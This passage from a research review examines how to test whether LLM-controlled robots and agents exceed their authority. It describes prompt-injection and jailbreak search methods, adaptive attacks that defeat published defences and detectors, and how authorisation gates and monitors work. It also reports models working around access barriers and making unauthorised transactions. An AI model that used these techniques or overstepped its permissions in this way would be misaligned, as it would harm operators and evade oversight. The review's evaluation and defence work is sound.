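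The loop also needs a target it can query many times. Huang and colleagues list computing cost and the need for significant access to the model as the main limits of such attacks. For the Go2, the researchers first got the robot to reveal its standing instructions. They then ran the loop on OpenAI's service with those instructions and read the finished prompts to the robot. An attacker model can miss approaches it doesn't usually use, and here it relied heavily on films and games. The loop also favors whatever raises the judge's score, which may include text that scores well without moving the robot.

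### From harmful actions to unauthorised ones

RoboPAIR is designed for jailbreaks, which aim to produce harmful actions. Driving to Station 103 isn't harmful, so a tester has to change several parts of the loop to use it on the hospital robot.

The attacker can no longer write the user's request, because if it could issue requests as the operator, the drive to 103 would be authorised. The operator's mission has to stay fixed while the attacker controls only a sign, a stored record or a tool message. CHAI's search over signs already works this way.

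The judge has to decide whether the mission permits the proposed action, so it needs the mission, the current state and the action. A judge that looked for harm instead would give the drive a low score every time, and the attacker model would get no useful feedback. When the mission names the destination, a few lines of code can check the proposed action against it, and the attacker can't fool the code with clever wording.

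The style of attack would change too, with the attacker searching for text that looks like a legitimate update to the mission. It would have no reason to disguise the request as a film scene, because models don't usually refuse to drive down a corridor. The syntax checker can stay as it is.

The controls also differ from those in jailbreak studies, which compare their attacks with a direct request that the model should refuse. Here the tester needs runs with no planted text, to check whether the robot goes to 103 anyway, and the runs with a legitimate change of destination, to measure false alarms.

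One of the seven RoboPAIR tasks comes close to an authority test, because it asks the robot to enter a keep-out zone. The Jackal and the Go2 refused all ten direct requests and obeyed all ten that used the fixed template. The task still falls short of an authority test because the user made the request, and the words "keep-out zone" gave the model a clue that something was wrong.

### Provoking invented permissions without an attacker

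The usual way to provoke a hallucinated permission is to make the permitted route harder and leave a forbidden one open.

Taking away a tool is one way to do this. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test in which a task needs web search but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI counts how often the model's final answer fails to mention this, and GPT-5.6 Sol left it out ten times as often as Astra. The test measures honest reporting, but it could test permissions if the tester removed the permitted tool and left a forbidden one that could finish the job. In the hospital, the tester could close the public corridor and leave the staff lift working.

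OpenAI also has a test that begins just after the agent meets a barrier, such as being denied access. Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. These runs had no outside safeguards, and the stakes were mostly low.

Time pressure is easy to add. Alam and colleagues included urgent pleas among their request styles, and a tester could give the hospital robot five minutes to reach Station 101 when the permitted route takes ten.

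Vague requests leave the agent to decide where its authority ends. OpenAI tested this in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Every task had a safe solution. The rate of unauthorised transactions was 38.0% for Sol and 6.8% for Astra. When the instructions included a policy on when to ask the user for approval, the rates fell to 7.4% and 4.3%. Much of Sol's overreach therefore seems to have come from unclear limits.

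These tests usually have no search loop, so the tester runs each task in the set and then stops. Running the same task again without the pressure is worthwhile because it helps show whether the pressure caused the behaviour. For example, an agent that takes the staff lift even when it has no deadline isn't reacting to the deadline. The method misses any pressure that the tester didn't think to apply.

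### What existing test sets leave out

Every method so far depends on a person or a model coming up with the right situation. In *Who Tests the Testers?*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how many situations existing test sets leave out. Their system, SafeAudit, mostly covers cases with no attacker, in which an ordinary or ambiguous request leads the agent to a harmful tool call.

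SafeAudit first gives a language model the list of tools and asks it for realistic sequences of calls and the ways each could go wrong. An agent may fail when it looks something up, for example by silently choosing one of two matching records. It may also act on a value that has changed since an earlier step, or fail to check whether an action took effect. The hospital robot would make the first mistake if it found two packages for the same patient and carried one without asking.

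The model then turns each pattern into specific test cases with different users and ways of delegating. Some users are in a hurry, and some have told the agent not to ask for confirmation. In the main experiment, the software stopped at 500 cases, 20 for each of 25 patterns.

To find out which of these cases an existing test set already covers, Chen and colleagues convert that test set into rules. For each of its cases, a model writes a rule about what the agent must or must not do that would have prevented the failure. The researchers reduce these to a short list and add the rules to the agent's instructions one at a time. If a new case is still unsafe after the last rule, they count it as uncovered:

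uncovered rate = (cases still unsafe under all the rules) / (all generated cases)

Across three established test sets and 12 environments, more than 20% of the cases SafeAudit generated were not covered by the existing tests, and that share grew as it generated more. Chen and colleagues don't claim to have found the whole gap, since the number of possible situations is unlimited.

The 20% figure depends on how the rules work. A case can stay unsafe because the test set lacks the right rule, or because the model doesn't follow a rule it has. The second is plausible because the main experiment used small models from 2024, such as GPT-4o-mini. Narrow rules would also raise the rate, and Chen and colleagues asked for specific rules because general ones didn't prevent the failures. The result is still good evidence that an agent can pass one of these tests and fail in the same environment, with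 the same tools, when the user asks differently.

### Defences that pass fixed tests

A wider set of situations doesn't help much if the attacks never adapt to the defence. The main evidence is *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. It tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, most of the defences failed more than 90% of the time.

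All the attacks come from the same loop, which proposes some attacks, scores them, selects the best and updates how it proposes new ones. In the search version, a language model mutates the best attempts so far, while the reinforcement learning version trains the attacker model itself. Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, so the loop has no natural stopping point.

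The results for each kind of defence were:

- Two defences change the prompt, either by marking the trusted text or by repeating the user's request after the untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the adaptive search more than 95%.
- MetaSecAlign trains the model to resist injection. The rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- Four detectors screen text for attacks. The search succeeded more than 90% of the time against three of them and 71% against the fourth.
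- MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with only a request to summarise what the tools returned. If both runs produce the same tool call, MELON blames the tool's output for it. The search succeeded 76% of the time without knowing about MELON. When the attacker knew how MELON worked, it added a condition that switched the instruction off during a summary, and the rate rose to 95%.

Human attackers did even better than the automated search. In a contest with more than 500 participants, they beat every defence they faced. On a subset of the tests, the human attackers collectively succeeded in every case, while the automated search succeeded in 69%. Even an adaptive automated test can therefore miss attacks that people would find.

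These attackers had advantages that someone taping a notice to a hospital wall would lack. Against the detectors, for instance, the search received the detector's confidence score after each attempt. An attacker without that access could still practise on a copy of the same model elsewhere, as in the CHAI experiments. More importantly, all 12 defences rely on a model to recognise or ignore malicious text. None checks a proposed destination against a mission the operator has signed, so the study provides no evidence that such a check would fail in the same way.

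*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot defence with a better record. A separate model turns general safety rules into precise ones for the robot's current surroundings, and software checks each plan against them. Under jailbreak attacks, the share of unsafe plans that the robot carried out fell from 92% to below 3%, and the paper reports that the defence also withstood adaptive attacks. The separate model never reads the user's words, which removes the easiest way to manipulate it. But it does read the robot's map of its surroundings, the kind of information that Liu and colleagues falsified. The defence's designers also ran the tests themselves, as had the designers of many of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke.

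### Results in developers' system cards

Developers now publish prompt injection results for their own models, sometimes including how many attempts the attacker had. The figures below come from Anthropic for Claude Opus 4.5, VentureBeat for Opus 4.6, Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) for Opus 5, and OpenAI for Astra. Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which people attack AI agents.

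| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browser | 100 | Off | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Web browser | 100 | On | 1.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 1 | Off | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | Off | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 200 | On | 57.1% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 1 | Not specified | 0.2% |
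| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | 15 | Not specified | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan | 15 | On | 8.5% |

The Opus 4.5 rates are the share of all attacks that succeeded. In OpenAI's Gray Swan figure, a scenario counts as broken if any of the 15 attempts succeeds.

The newest models are much harder to attack than their predecessors. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Opus 5 as a browser agent succeeded in any of 129 scenarios. But attack success also depends heavily on the kind of task. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, while a single attempt on a graphical interface succeeded almost one time in five.

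In Anthropic's Gray Swan comparison, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time, compared with 27.0% in OpenAI's. A difference that large for the same model means that the attacks, settings or safeguards differed. Opus 5's apparent large lead over Astra may therefore partly reflect differences between the two developers' tests.

OpenAI's version uses a fixed set of 1,810 attacks selected from contests earlier in 2026. The attacker doesn't revise them after seeing how Astra responds. Given the results of Nasr and colleagues, 8.5% is better read as a lower bound on what a determined attacker could achieve.

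OpenAI's internal test uses an automated attacker, GPT-Red. Astra resisted 99.79% of GPT-Red's indirect injections, up from 96.23% for the earlier model. OpenAI also trained Astra against GPT-Red, so Astra may have learned to resist specifically the kinds of attack GPT-Red tends to generate.

Repeated attempts also matter for a robot, because it can encounter the same notice on a wall on every trip. If each trip carried an independent 0.2% risk, the robot would obey the notice at least once in 15 trips about 3% of the time (1 − 0.998¹⁵). The rate for Opus 5 was lower, at 2.0%, perhaps because its failures clustered in a few weak scenarios. If the notice outside Station 101 were one of those scenarios, the average would greatly understate the risk to that robot.

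## How does a test decide that an agent exceeded its authority?

Suppose the hospital robot plans a route to Station 103, turns around halfway and delivers the package to Station 101. Two testers could each follow a reasonable rule and disagree about whether the robot passed. Before the trial, the tester therefore has to choose the rule and the evidence that will decide the result.

### What a scorable test contains

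The test needs a written statement of what the robot may do. Without one, the scorer has to guess the operator's wishes afterwards, already knowing what the robot did. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses a table that marks each robot function as allowed, forbidden or needing review, depending on the type of room. Chepuri and Srivastava use the mission the operator signed.

The test also needs a matched harmless version of the task, because otherwise a robot that refuses everything would pass. *RoboJailBench* (Yeke, Cai and colleagues, 2026) pairs every picture of a scene with two instructions that the robot could physically carry out, such as staying in a public area and entering a restricted one. For a test of authority, the two versions should differ as little as possible. Chepuri and Srivastava propose pairing each mission with a safe alternative that changes one field,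 such as the destination.

The test needs a record of what happened that is independent of the agent's own report, because that report may be false. The record could be a simulator's list of object positions or a lift's log.

Finally, the tester needs a rule that separates proposing an action, attempting it and completing it. The agent proposes an action when it writes the action into a plan, and attempts it when it sends the tool call. The action is complete when it takes effect. If the agent sends tool calls without planning ahead, proposing and attempting are the same event.

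### One trial, four success rates

Suppose a notice tells the robot to take the staff lift, drive to Station 103 and release the package there. The mission permits none of these actions. The model includes all three in its plan but sends calls only for the lift and the drive. The robot takes the lift, but a closed door stops it from reaching Station 103.

The attack success rate for this trial is 100% if the tester counts proposed actions, 67% if they count attempted actions, 33% if they count completed actions, and 0% if they count only full completion of the attacker's goal.

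Attempted actions are a better measure of the model than completed ones, because an action that is blocked now may not be blocked later. Completed actions measure the whole system, including any gate that blocks unauthorized actions. A study that reports only completed actions may credit the model with restraint when the gate was what stopped it.

### An attack on simulated robots, from threat model to score

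In *When Prompts Control Robots*, Nagaraja, Bagari and Bahsi (2026) scored attempts and completed actions separately in the household simulator AI2-THOR. Their target was LLaMAR, software in which one language model plans for a team of robots, chooses each robot's next action and judges whether the work is finished.

The attacker can see the kitchen and knows the robots' names, but doesn't know the model's prompt. The attacker can insert text into either the task text, as if someone had broken into the job queue, or the list of observations, as if a robot had read a notice on the counter. LLaMAR had no filter against either kind of insertion.

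In the main experiment, one robot had to put bread, lettuce and a tomato in the fridge, and the attacker usually wanted it to break a mug and an egg. Nagaraja and colleagues wrote the attack in five framings. A program with no language model in it then read the simulator's records to score both the attacker's goal and the robot's task, so the injected text couldn't influence the score. The table gives averages over ten runs per framing, five through each channel:

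| Framing | Attacker's actions attempted | Attacker's actions completed | Food put away |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | – | 77% |
| Plain order | 35% | 35% | 73% |
| Fake system override | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| False notice of contamination | 65% | 65% | 37% |
| False report of a broken fridge | 20% | 10% | 0% |
| Command in the simulator's own format | 65% | 65% | 50% |

Tests need to measure whether a robot complies with an attack separately from whether the attack disrupts its task. The false report about the fridge, which told the robot to use the bin instead, had the lowest attack success rate, yet the robot put no food away in any of the ten runs. In 10 of 80 single-robot runs, the robot finished its task but also did at least part of what the attacker wanted, so a monitor that checked only whether the task was finished would have passed those runs.

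The model completed almost every action it attempted, so the simulator rarely stopped it. Whether partial success counted affected the results much more. Nagaraja and colleagues classify 35 of the 50 runs in the table as achieving the attacker's goal, but the average share of the goal completed was only 45%. The 35 must therefore include partial successes, and the figures imply that about 10 runs achieved the whole goal and 25 achieved half of it. The attack success rate is 70% if any part of the goal counts, 45% if each part counts separately, and about 20% if only the whole goal counts.

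The channel mattered most for the plain order, which achieved 50% of the attacker's goal through the task text and 20% through the observations. The two channels differed by at most ten percentage points for the fake override, the contamination notice and the formatted command. This fits the role confusion that Ye and colleagues measured.

Injected observations had less effect when the goal was longer. When the attacker wanted the robot to shut a knife in the microwave, which takes four steps in order, those three framings achieved 15% of the goal through the observations, down from 63% for the mug and egg. Through the task text they still achieved 45%. Nagaraja and colleagues attribute the difference to the planner, which they say doesn't read the observations. This explanation is doubtful, because in a later experiment of theirs the planner turned an injected observation into new subtasks.

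With two robots, the scorer also has to record which robot did what. When the false notice appeared only in the first robot's observations, the second robot carried out some of the attacker's actions in all five runs, but the first robot never did so when the notice appeared only in the second's. LLaMAR writes both robots' actions in one model call, and the first robot's observations and action come first. The second robot averaged 2.0 of the attacker's actions per run and the first only 0.6, so a scorer that checked only the robot under attack would have missed most of them. Giving each robot its own call stopped the spread in five further runs, although a reworded notice later spread in one of five.

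These samples are small. The attack spread in all five runs of the first two-robot test, but in only three of five runs in a repeat. Nagaraja and colleagues also tested only one model, GPT-4o-mini, and the framings may rank differently on others.

LLaMAR can't read text in camera images, so they added the notice directly to the list of observations. They call their rates an upper bound because a real camera would sometimes miss or misread the notice. The effect of distance on Ling and colleagues' ground vehicle suggests that this could lower the rates substantially. But the bound accounts only for errors in reading the notice. The five framings were fixed, and a search like CHAI's might find wording that works better than any of them.

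### Inspecting the final state

The program that scored the kitchen runs is an example of state-based scoring. The best-known version for software agents is *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which simulates an office, a chat service, a travel agency and a bank. It contains 97 user tasks, which are combined with attackers' goals to make 629 test cases. Each user task has a short function that compares the state before and after the run to determine whether the agent did the job. Each attacker's goal has a similar function that checks whether the attacker achieved it.

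This gives three measures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent solves with no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it solves the user's task without harmful side effects.
- The targeted attack success rate is the share in which the attacker's goal is met.

An attack success rate needs to be read alongside the agent's success rate on ordinary tasks. The more capable models of 2024 were easier to attack, which Debenedetti and colleagues think may be because weaker models often fail to carry out the attacker's task even after accepting it. A clumsy robot would also look secure if it accepted the attacker's task but failed to complete it.

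Code gives the same verdict every time, and injected text can't influence that verdict. But comparing the start and end states misses violations that don't change the end state. The hospital robot could cut through a private office on its way to Station 101 and still finish in the correct position, and an agent can read a private file without changing anything. The final state also doesn't show whether an approval was still in force, so the customer-service benchmark that Santos-Grueiro tested gave full credit for unauthorised changes. The functions also cover only the goals that someone thought to write down.

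Debenedetti and colleagues designed AgentDojo so that others could add tasks, attacks and defences. Later tests cover some of what it left out. AuthorizationBench scores overreach when there is no attacker. *Risky-Bench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses long errands, such as ordering food and booking travel, and also attacks the agent's memory and standing instructions. It uses a language-model judge to score the whole run instead of inspecting the final state.

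### Checking each action against a policy

A policy check compares every action in the log with the written permissions, so it can catch the trip through the private office. Qin and colleagues give an example from a simulated kitchen. A robot has to move a mug to the dining table, and it may open the cabinet only with a supervisor's approval. The mug isn't visible on the counter. One robot opens the cabinet without asking, finds the mug and finishes the task. Another asks for approval, waits 1.2 seconds for it, then does the same. Both get a perfect task score and leave the kitchen in the same state, but the policy check records a violation only for the first robot, for one of the four functions it used.

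Opening a cabinet is harmless, so this tests for safe but unauthorised actions. One violation in four actions gives a rate of 25%, but the same violation would give a lower rate on a longer trip. For the hospital robot, the share of trips with at least one violation would be more useful.

Qin and colleagues ran four simulated planners through 25 scenarios with restricted functions. A planner built only to finish tasks completed all 25 but had an unauthorised-action rate of 34%. A planner with a permission filter had no violations and completed 84% of the tasks. The filtered planner was almost certain to have no violations, because the filter and the scorer both apply written permissions.

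A third planner's violation rate was only 5%, although it did not take permissions into account. It gave low scores to actions outside its training, and these often happened to be the restricted ones. A low violation rate therefore doesn't prove that an agent respects limits. To test that, the tester would have to restrict something the robot does readily and see whether it stops.

The check can give the wrong result if the table or the log is flawed. If the table lists "pick up" without naming the object, the robot can carry the wrong package and the check will report no violation. If the log omits an approval, the check flags an authorised action. Entries in the table may also conflict. Qin and colleagues included such conflicts on purpose and rewarded the more cautious choice because there was no right answer. They wrote the permissions themselves and plan to have outside experts review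 them.

### Language-model judges

Some limits can't be listed in a table. For example, whether "take this to the nurses" covers Station 103 depends on what the words mean in that hospital. A language model can at least be used to judge such cases, but text that fooled the agent may also fool the judge. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided language-model judges for this reason.

The published agreement figures measure different things and are less reassuring than they look. In Risky-Bench, two people checked each of the judge's verdicts and corrected fewer than 5%. If they saw the verdict before deciding, as is common in this kind of review, they may have accepted some errors. Zheng and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.93 between two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6, which disagreed on 3.4% of cases. Two models can make the same mistake, so agreement with human labels is a better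 test. On that measure, the HALLPERM detector did much better than the judge in *MIRAGE-Bench*.

Even a small error rate is a problem when violations are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 trips contain a violation, and the judge wrongly flags 3% of the others. It would report about 30 violations that never happened, three times the real number.

Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SafeAgentBench*, used a state check and a GPT-4 judge on the same household agents. They measured how often each agent carried out hazardous instructions:

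| Agent design | State check | GPT-4 judge |
|---|---|---|
| Lota-Bench | 60% | 38% |
| MLDT | 54% | 69% |
| ProgPrompt | 51% | 68% |
| PCA-EVAL | 36% | 17% |
| KARMA | 47% | 47% |

Lota-Bench was the riskiest of the nine designs by the state check, and MLDT was the riskiest by the judge. The results differ partly because the judge read the instruction and scored the proposed plan, while the state check scored completed actions. Yin and colleagues point out that AI2-THOR can't represent some results, such as a wet floor, and that its physics sometimes makes a sound plan fail. That would explain why MLDT's rate is higher under the judge, but not why Lota-Bench's is lower. For Lota-Bench, either the judge rejected plans that worked, or the state check accepted results that didn't match the instruction.

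For the hospital robot, code should check the fields in the mission, such as the package, destination and deadline. A judge model could assess the rest using only the mission and the log, not the robot's own account. People could also score a sample of trips without seeing the judge's verdicts.

### What the robot benchmarks leave out

The three robot benchmarks differ most in whether they test authority at all:

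| Benchmark | What it scores | What it leaves out | Safe but unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmbodiedGovBench | Actions in a simulated home, against written permissions | Attackers | Yes |
| SafeAgentBench | Whether the agent carries out hazardous tasks | Whether anyone permitted the action | No |
| RoboJailBench | A yes or no to an instruction about one picture | Any execution of the action | In a few categories |

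EmbodiedGovBench also tests whether a robot follows orders from a person who intervenes partway through a task. The task-only planner never detected these orders, while the filtered planner always did. Qin and colleagues combine this measure with many others in one overall score, which is less useful than the separate rates for judging whether a robot stayed within its authority.

SafeAgentBench has 450 hazardous tasks and 300 safe ones for comparison. In a typical hazardous task, the user tells the robot to break a vase. Because the user asked for the action, the only issue is whether it does damage. The detour to Station 103, by contrast, does no damage, but nobody asked for it.

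RoboJailBench comes closer, because its 18 categories include trespassing, unauthorised recording and theft. The model sees one picture and one instruction and must answer "okay" or "deny". Yeke and colleagues combine the share of harmful instructions it rejects, SR, with the share of harmless ones it accepts, UR, in a harmonic mean:

2 × SR × UR / (SR + UR)

A model that denies everything scores zero. But the forbidden instructions often contain words such as "secretly" or "restricted", so a model can reject them without knowing who permitted what. An instruction such as "deliver to Station 103" contains no such clue.

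Yeke and colleagues tested Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, a reasoning model for robots. With no attack, it rejected 88% of the harmful instructions and accepted 98% of the harmless ones. Under the strongest attack, which rewords the instruction, it accepted at least 94% of the harmful ones in four of the six sets of pictures. When Yeke and colleagues tried Ravichandran and colleagues' defence on their own pictures, it cut the success rate of the RoboPAIR attack from 81% to 31% but made no difference to the rewording attack. Ravichandran and colleagues had reported a much lower success rate, under 3%, with their defence, but Yeke and colleagues had to adapt it to still pictures.

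ASIMOV, a benchmark from Google DeepMind researchers that Yeke and colleagues cite, tests semantic safety, meaning whether an action would be harmful in its setting. Like SafeAgentBench, it does not test whether a principal permitted the action.

### From simulation to hardware

Attempt rates measured in a simulator should carry over to a real robot better than completion rates. A planner that reads text should make much the same choice in both settings, provided the robot's software gives it the same text, but completing the action also depends on cameras, motors and doors.

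The simulator may make an attack look stronger by supplying perfectly legible text, or it may hide damage. In another of the kitchen tasks, the robot had to slice four foods, including the egg that the attacker wanted broken. AI2-THOR lets a robot slice an egg it has already broken, so the robot's average task score under the contamination notice was 90%. A real robot that broke the egg first could have sliced at most three of the four foods, so the simulator understated the harm, as Nagaraja and colleagues point out.

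Simulated homes also lack much of what determines authority in a hospital, such as shift changes, withdrawn approvals and packages belonging to particular patients. A tester can add these as entries in a table, as Qin and colleagues did with permissions. But they acknowledge nobody has shown that a high score on their benchmark predicts fewer incidents in use.

It would help to repeat some of the simulated trials on a real robot, using the same missions, notices and scoring rule. If the attempt rates match but the completion rates differ, the hardware probably explains the difference. If the attempt rates also differ, the simulator probably gives the model different information than the robot's sensors do.

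## Can a check outside the model stop unauthorised actions?

Most of the results so far describe the actions that models propose. A gate outside the model decides which of those actions run, so a robot could still deliver to the right station even if its planner obeyed every notice on the wall. The planner may propose any action, but the gate works only if nothing the planner outputs can give it authority.

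Chepuri and Srivastava built AuthGuard-R around this rule. They assume the attacker fully controls the planner and knows how the gate works, so the gate's decision can't depend on the model resisting injection or producing truthful explanations.

### Signing the mission

The process starts before the robot moves. The operator makes a request in ordinary language, and a component called the mission compiler turns it into a structured record. For the hospital delivery, the record might look like this:

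| Field | Permitted value |
|---|---|
| Robot | This delivery robot only |
| Actions and tools | Navigate, carry, use obstacle sensors |
| Object | Package P1 |
| Regions | Pharmacy Desk A, public corridor, Station 101 |
| Limits | A maximum speed |
| State conditions | Release the package only at Station 101 |
| Expiry | 14:30 |

The compiler may use a language model to fill in the fields, but ordinary software checks the format and the operator has to confirm the result. The operator's system then signs the record by computing a code from the record and a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the code, and changing any field makes the code invalid. The record also contains a number that is used only once, so an attacker can't replay a mission the robot has already completed.

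### Checking one action

Suppose the planner has read the notice and proposes driving to Station 103. AuthGuard-R handles the proposal as follows:

1. Software converts the planner's output into a standard form with fields for the type of action, object, destination, numerical settings and tool. If a field is missing or ambiguous, the software rejects the proposal or asks for clarification. It must not guess, for instance by substituting the nearest package for one it can't identify.
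2. The gate verifies the signature and checks that the mission is still active, hasn't expired and names this robot.
3. The gate compares each field with the mission. Station 103 isn't a permitted destination, so the gate rejects the action and records the reason.
4. If every field had matched, the gate would have checked whether the action needed further approval. Entering a restricted area might require a supervisor as well as the operator.
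5. A separate safety gate would then have checked the action for physical hazards.

The robot acts only if both gates accept:

Exec(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) ∧ G_S(s, a)

Here G_A is the authorisation decision, G_S is the safety decision, and ∧ means "and". If the authorisation gate crashes, the robot must not run the planner's raw output instead. A short list of emergency actions, such as stopping, can remain available under a separate policy.

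AuthGuard-R also labels every value with its source, such as operator, trusted sensor, camera, memory or model. Each field has a list of sources that may set it. Only an authenticated operator or supervisor can set the destination, while a trusted sensor can update the robot's position. The labels don't show whether a value is true.

These labels add little for the notice, because Station 103 doesn't match the mission anyway. They matter more for conditions about the surroundings. For example, if the rule is "enter the room only if it is empty", a sign reading "room empty" couldn't satisfy it, because text from a camera can't be used to mark the room as empty. A false reading from a trusted sensor could still mark an occupied room as empty.

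### MissionPAIR and the 109 rejections

To test the gate, Chepuri and Srivastava needed attacks that change a mission without causing obvious danger. Their search method, MissionPAIR, is similar to the RoboPAIR loop, but it rewards departures from the mission instead of harm. For each action, it computes

D_M(a, s, t) = Σⱼ wⱼdⱼ / Σⱼ wⱼ

where dⱼ is 1 if field j violates the mission and 0 otherwise, and wⱼ is the field's importance. If a mission protects six equally important fields and only the destination is wrong, the score is 1/6. A plan's score is that of its worst action, because one unauthorised action is enough to break the mission.

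The attacker searches for text that maximises this score, provided that the robot can carry out the plan and the safety gate accepts every step. Code checks these conditions.

The trials covered six kinds of change, including a different destination, object or region. Chepuri and Srivastava ran each kind ten times per model with prewritten texts, and ten times with a second model that revised the text after seeing the planner's reply. The table shows how often the planner proposed an action that broke the mission:

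| Planner | Prewritten texts | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 |

These counts add up to 109 unauthorised proposals in 240 trials, and the gate rejected all of them. How often the models made such proposals depended heavily on the kind of change involved. With the prewritten texts, Claude proposed the wrong object in all ten trials but never changed the destination. Neither model activated a tool or sensor that the mission hadn't granted. Letting the attacker adapt made it less successful against Qwen, perhaps because the attacker was a small Qwen model.

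The 109 rejections mainly show that the gate works as its designers intended. A trial counted as a violation only if the planner changed a field that the mission protected, and the gate checks those same fields, so a correctly programmed gate should reject every counted violation. The adaptive attacker also wasn't searching for weaknesses in the gate, because it saw only the planner's replies.

One failure during development is more informative. In an early scenario, the robot was supposed to return to base only when its battery was low, but the mission permitted a return without that condition, so the gate accepted one. After the researchers added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it. They don't say whether this case is among the 109.

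Chepuri and Srivastava compared the two gates on a separate set of 11 handmade attacks. The safety gate alone allowed all 11, as expected, since the researchers had designed the actions to be physically safe. The safety gate and AuthGuard-R together blocked all 11 and still allowed all seven legitimate actions, though seven is too few to give a useful false-alarm rate. The researchers call their results preliminary.

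### What the proofs assume

Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that an attacker can't get an unauthorised action past the gate, under certain assumptions. Their main theorem bounds the attacker's chance of success:

Adv_auth ≤ Adv_forge + Adv_collision

The terms on the right are the chances of forging a signature and of finding two different missions with the same digital fingerprint. Both are negligible with well-designed cryptography.

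An attacker could also win if the gate misjudged an action under a genuine mission. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the gate's policy check is correct. It therefore shows that an attacker can get past a gate that otherwise works perfectly only by breaking the cryptography. It does not establish how often real gates meet that condition.

For the hospital robot, the guarantee relies on several things that cryptography can't provide:

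| Assumption | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The mission is correct | The operator confirms the wrong package, or the mission omits a condition |
| The standard form describes the real action | A software bug gives two different tool calls the same description |
| Perception is correct | The robot's positioning system reports Station 101 when the robot is at 103 |
| Every command passes through the gate | Another program sends commands directly to the motors |
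| The mission records are reliable | Restoring an old backup makes a completed mission active again |

Security engineers call the fourth assumption complete mediation. An attacker on the robot's internal network, as in Dorzhiev's LiDAR test, could break both this assumption and the one about perception, so the gate also depends on protecting that network.

As with commit-time authorisation, a long movement also needs repeated checks.

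### Watching the robot while it moves

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) tested a gate combined with a monitor that keeps checking after the action begins. The same group created EmbodiedGovBench. Their framework records each robot function's required permissions, risk level and permitted environments. Before a function starts, the gate can allow it, refuse it, ask a person or change its settings, for example by lowering the speed near people. A recovery component handles violations that the monitor detects later.

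The test consisted of 1,000 trials in simulation, using six robot functions and four environments. About half the trials contained an unauthorised request, such as entering a forbidden zone. The gate made these decisions:

| | Unauthorised request | Authorised request |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked | 490 | 0 |
| Allowed | 17 | 493 |

The gate intercepted an average of 96.2% of unauthorised requests across five sets of 200 trials, or 490 of 507 (96.6%) when the counts are pooled. According to Qin and colleagues, the 17 misses depended on context, as when the robot used a registered function in an environment where the rules didn't permit it. A simpler set of fixed rules intercepted 59.5%.

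The check rejected none of the 493 authorised requests. Qin and colleagues attribute this to the simulation's clear separation between authorised and unauthorised requests, and expect false rejections in real use. A request to take a package "to the nurses", for example, would be harder to classify.

In the other trials, the robot started an authorised action and the simulator then introduced a violation, such as excessive force or a person coming too close. The monitor detected 61.3% of these violations, while gates that checked only before the action detected none. This is the best argument for having a monitor, since a robot may start along a permitted corridor and then turn into a private office.

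However, Qin and colleagues chose the detection probability themselves, so the 61.3% doesn't measure how well a real monitor would work. They set the probability to 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in the four environments, an average of 0.6. When they set it to 1.0 everywhere, detection rose to 96.4%. They recognise that this could look circular, but argue that the results still show a real trade-off because a more sensitive monitor would raise more false alarms. They don't report the monitor's false-alarm rate, so the size of that increase is unknown.

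Detection rates also varied widely by type of violation. The monitor detected 73.5% of speed violations, 50.3% of entries into forbidden zones and 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close. The last figure is low mainly because the monitor did not take people into account in most of the environments.

The scores of 100% for AuthGuard-R and 96.2% for this framework do not show that AuthGuard-R is the better gate, because the tests differed. In the AuthGuard-R trials, language models produced the violations after reading injected text, whereas Qin and colleagues used a simulator to draw them at random. The AuthGuard-R trials also counted only violations of fields the gate was designed to check, while Qin and colleagues included cases in which their rules failed to recognise a violation. Neither test used a physical robot, and nobody has run both gates on the same set of proposals.

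### Approving access in a browser

The evidence from software agents is stronger because researchers can place the check at the service that carries out the action. In *The Agent Clicks Approve* (Hossen, 2026), browser agents worked in accounts where the user was already signed in. The experiments covered two actions that give outsiders lasting access: approving another application's request to use the account and registering a webhook. A webhook is an address to which a service automatically sends account information, in this case billing events.

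In the approval tests, the user asked only for a summary of a page. A short note on the page presented the approval as a step holding up the work. In the webhook tests, the user asked the agent to finish any pending setup tasks, and the page supplied the attacker's address. With no defence in place, agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 completed the unauthorised action in all 73 attack runs. When the page carried a harmless note instead, they did not attempt it in any of 92 runs.

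Hossen then told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access and that it should treat page text as untrusted. The approval attack still succeeded in 7 of 10 runs. On an earlier version of the pages, which labelled the injected note as untrusted in the page's code, the attack succeeded in 1 of 10. A developer who tested the instruction only on those earlier pages would have thought it worked well.

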